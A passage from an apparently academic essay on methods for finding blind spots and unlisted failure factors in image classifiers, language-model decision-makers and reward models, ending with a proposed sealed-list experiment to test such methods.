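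The researchers already knew about the drains when they tried an algorithm, which clustered the model's activations within each class. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a radiologist looking through those clusters might well have noticed them. The same procedure barely separated the known subgroups in bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

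The data did not record chest tubes, but any radiologist would be familiar with them, and a person came up with the idea of considering them. GPT-4o also proposed chest tubes in the 2024 LADDER experiments, but the example had by then been in the literature for five years, so GPT-4o's training data probably included it.

In Bansal and Weld's 2018 experiment, most of the first five confident classifier errors that a bandit search found were pictures of tabby cats near what looked like a cage. The obvious prediction was that the classifier would mistake black cats for dogs, because the training photographs included no black cats. The search found the pictures, and the researchers described what they had in common. Five pictures cannot show whether the cage, the striped coat or some other shared detail caused the errors, and Bansal and Weld reported no test on other photographs. Even if the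 cage was the cause, background is one of the first things most engineers would suspect.

In another case, PlaneSpot returned a group of broccoli photographs with many natural errors, and all three of Johnson and colleagues' viewers described the group as broccoli on pizza. But the COCO annotations mark both broccoli and pizza, so a simple search over them could have found the same combination. The viewers' agreement doesn't show that the weakness was real, and the researchers gave no separate test result for this group.

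### Blind spots on a two-dimensional map

Plumb and colleagues also looked for blind spots by eye. They drew the same kind of two-dimensional map that PlaneSpot uses and coloured each point by the classifier's confidence in the correct class, so that blind spots would appear as pale areas.

The maps showed several blind spots that earlier studies had documented. Many were small or oddly shaped, so standard clustering would probably not return them. For example, frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster. The maps also showed further weaknesses with similarly small or odd shapes. Black-and-white photographs of baseball teams formed a tiny cluster among the baseball gloves, and gloves away from a baseball field gradually merged with ordinary baseball scenes where confidence was also low.

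These blind spots were expressible, since the activations separated them from other images. The grouping step would have lost them, but a person looking at the map could still find them.

One map corrected an earlier study's conclusion that an ImageNet classifier recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by the hands holding it. On the map, the classifier did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, but worse on tench underwater. Plumb and colleagues then took 40 pictures of each kind from Google Images. The classifier got all 40 right for tench in hands, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. This is a rare check on fresh data, though chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 40 and 35 about 5% of the time.

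A blind spot is easier to see when you know it is there, so they asked a colleague to pick a class that earlier studies had not discussed. The colleague chose "library". Using the map, they found two weaknesses, in views of a library from outside and in pictures of a single bookshelf. They did not report testing either weakness on new pictures, and the bookshelf errors may be a labelling problem, because "bookcase" is a separate ImageNet class.

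A group's name can also point to the wrong factor. The classifier's confidence was low for ties in pictures with buses, but the real factor may be the tie's size rather than the bus, because the tie often belongs to the bus driver and covers only a few pixels.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

A recent example from images is the vintage look that Yu and colleagues found in portraits in 2025, an unrecorded attribute that the researchers named by looking. For language models, a program can also supply the idea. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied seven models from 2025 that made yes-or-no decisions on job, loan and university applications. They looked for attributes that change the decision without the model citing them in its written reasoning:

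1. A program clusters the applications and gives 30 typical ones to a language model, without the decisions. The language model proposes attributes that could matter.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without. A check for unintended differences between the versions removed 42% of the proposed attributes.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the attribute has no effect, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other.
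4. The program discards any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, and corrects for the number of attributes tested.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate on 2,500 loan applications was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Changing the religion this way therefore turned about 90 more rejections into approvals than approvals into rejections, which would almost never happen by chance.

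The procedure recovered gender and race biases that other researchers had found by hand in the same hiring data. It also found biases involving attributes that they had not examined. QwQ-32B's interview selection rate was 4 points higher when the résumé mentioned Spanish, although the job description did not require it. Proficient English raised loan approval rates by 2 to 5 points in three models, and a formal tone raised them by 3 to 4 points in two.

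The confirmation is stronger than in any of the image cases. The language model generated its ideas without access to any decisions, and each test used between 766 and 2,500 applications. A single run can still miss a bias. On one model, all five runs found the gender bias, but only four found the one about English.

The evidence that these factors are new is weaker. Arcuschin and colleagues compared them only with earlier manual research. A follow-up test suggested that the Spanish effect partly reflects ethnicity or culture, which that research had covered. A bank's compliance staff would probably think of English proficiency. Spanish, English and formality therefore look like unrecorded attributes.

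These methods have found stranger possible biases in reward models, whose scores developers use to train language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of answers and their scores from RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model from 2024. After a check on altered answers, six possible biases remained, including ones involving prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. Retraining on data designed to counter the biases made reward models more robust, which suggests that at least some of the biases were real. A team listing possible biases might include length and confident tone but never think of numerical statements of uncertainty, though no team was asked to make such a list.

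People also find new factors without such a tool. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five reward models and found known biases, such as length and overconfidence. They also found new biases toward the styles of particular language models and the order of the answers.

Some findings that seem new describe factors that were already recorded. Saban clustered 363 conversation tasks by which of five language models failed on them. All five failed on a cluster of 162 tasks, which he calls "deep-context collapse" because most came late in long conversations, but the dataset already records each task's depth in its conversation. Another cluster contained ten tasks that DeepSeek always passed and the GPT and Claude models nearly always failed. Saban offers this pattern only as a hypothesis.

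Peng and colleagues cite what may be the best candidate for an unlisted factor in a language model. In a comparison of two sizes of OLMo 2, a model from 2024, the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", and few engineers would think to list that skill.

| Finding | Likely grade | Source of the idea | Check on fresh data | Check that it was new |
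|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs without drains | Unrecorded attribute | A radiologist | None, but covered the whole test set | None |
| Tabby cats near a cage | Unrecorded attribute | Researchers looking at errors from a search | None | None |
| Broccoli on pizza | New combination | Viewers of a PlaneSpot group | No separate result | None |
| Tench underwater | Unrecorded attribute | Researchers looking at a map | 40 web pictures of each kind | Against one earlier study |
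| Spanish ability | Unrecorded attribute, perhaps a proxy for ethnicity | A language model | Rewritten applications | Against earlier manual work |
| Quantified uncertainty | Possibly an unlisted factor | Automatic explanations | Indirect, through retraining | None |
| Archaic spelling | Possibly an unlisted factor | Automatically learned features | None described by Peng and colleagues | None |

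The two factors most likely to be ones that nobody had listed are also the least well confirmed. For the images, an algorithm or a map usually narrowed down what to look at, and a person then recognised the factor.

### Why planted benchmarks cannot settle the question

To test these methods, researchers plant blind spots using attributes that the dataset already records. As Johnson and colleagues point out, such tests only measure whether a method can find groups that someone has already annotated, so a good score is weak evidence that it can find unlisted factors.

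The scoring can also penalise the result that engineers want. If a method returns a group of dogs in plastic cones, a real weakness that nobody planted, the benchmark will count the group as a false discovery or at best ignore it. Tuning a method to such a benchmark may therefore train it to leave out unlisted factors.

### What pretrained models can contribute

The optimistic view is that these methods can find unlisted factors because any team's own list is short. A few engineers know only the failures they have met, while an embedding or a language model draws on photographs and text from millions of people. For example, a team that tests a loan model may include nobody who has applied for a loan in a second language. A factor counts as new if the team hadn't thought of it, even if someone elsewhere has described it.

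Peng and colleagues make the strongest version of this case, for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding x as a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from the list as x̂. In one common version, training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × Σ |z|

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises nonzero numbers, and λ sets the balance between them. Each number often comes to respond to a single concept. Unlike with a concept bottleneck model, nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand.

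To look for blind spots, an engineer could select the autoencoder features that best predict the model's errors, ask a language model to describe what inputs with high values on those features have in common, and test that description directly. One autoencoder trained on speeches in the US Congress learned features that hardly any team would list, including one for phrases that stress negation or absence and another for people named Katie or Kathryn. When researchers used this procedure to find what predicts outcomes such as engagement with headlines, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model did.

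On the pessimistic view, these models contain only concepts that were already common in their training data. A hazard peculiar to one hospital's new scanner may have appeared too rarely, or too recently, for an embedding to separate it from everything else. An autoencoder can't recover the distinction, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original embedding. The range is narrower when a language model has to propose the factors, just as vocabulary limits how a group can be described. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure never tests a bias that the language model doesn't propose, and the biases it found were fairly ordinary. Engineers can also ask the same language model to help with their own list, in which case the factors it suggests would already be on it.

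The evidence favours the optimists on unrecorded attributes. On unlisted factors, the pessimists' argument is stronger against methods that start from words than against methods that group failures first. Ordinary concepts can combine in unexpected ways, and a person may recognise a group that no prepared phrase describes. Some features also don't come from an outside model. Wang and colleagues found their group of vine snakes and clocks using influence embeddings, which they computed from the classifier and its own training data. But none of these cases clearly involves something rare or absent in the data used to produce the features, which is where the pessimists would expect discovery to fail.

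### A sealed-list test

An experiment could settle much of this:

1. Before anyone looks at the model's errors, several teams of engineers who know the system separately write down every factor that they think could affect its failures. They may use a language model. They then seal the lists.
2. Other people, who haven't seen the lists, run the discovery method and describe what it returns. A comparison group spends the same amount of time looking at a random sample of errors.
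3. Both groups test their descriptions on new inputs, with a minimum gap and a correction for the number of descriptions.
4. Judges receive the confirmed findings in random order, mixed with reworded entries from the lists. Without knowing where each item came from, they decide whether the lists cover it.

The judges need a strict rule for deciding whether a list already covers a finding, because a vague entry such as "unusual backgrounds" could cover almost anything. A reasonable rule is that the list covers a finding only if varying every factor on the list in tests would have produced inputs of that kind. For example, "Weather: rain or fog" would not cover snow. The reworded entries show how often the judges mistake a listed factor for a new one.

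The comparison group matters because people can find weaknesses without an algorithm. In Johnson and colleagues' study, 35% of the hypotheses people formed by looking at random errors were correct. If people find as many unlisted factors by looking at random errors as they do with the method, the discoveries should be credited to the people.

If the lists miss 5 of 20 confirmed findings, the estimated share of unlisted factors is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 49%, so a convincing test would need several models. If the lists cover all 20, the true share could still be as high as 14%.

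A separate team could also plant a factor that the sealed lists don't cover. This would give the test a known right answer that did not come from the engineers' own ideas.

The test can't find inexpressible factors, because the method never returns them. To find those, the engineers would have to keep the lists and the findings and compare both with failures that occur later in use. If a later failure appears in neither, they can train a simple classifier on the method's features to see whether it can separate such failures from similar successes. If it can't, the factor was probably inexpressible. If it can, the collected data may have contained too few examples of the failure, or the method may have lost them when grouping.

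### Studies that come close

None of the studies above combines all these steps, though Arcuschin and colleagues come closest. The earlier manual research on the same résumés served as a rough list, the language model worked without seeing the decisions, and large tests confirmed its ideas. But the earlier researchers were not trying to list everything that might matter, and Arcuschin and colleagues decided for themselves what counted as new.

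*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) compared the objects people expected a classifier to use with the objects it did use. Paid workers looked at pictures of rooms and chose the objects needed to identify each room, adding any that the software had missed. Other workers saw which pixels had most influenced the classifier and named the objects there. In one case, the classifier mistook a kitchen for a conference room. It had relied on a chair and the ceiling, and not on the microwave, oven, counter or sink.

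An object that the classifier relied on but people considered irrelevant resembles a finding missing from a sealed list, although the workers listed what should identify a room rather than what might cause a failure. People also supplied the words for both sides of the comparison, so a factor could appear only if someone looking at the highlighted pixels could name it.

The benchmark published with *GH-ESD* is nearly the opposite of a sealed-list test, because experts wrote the list after studying the errors, and the dataset excludes any errors the list doesn't cover.
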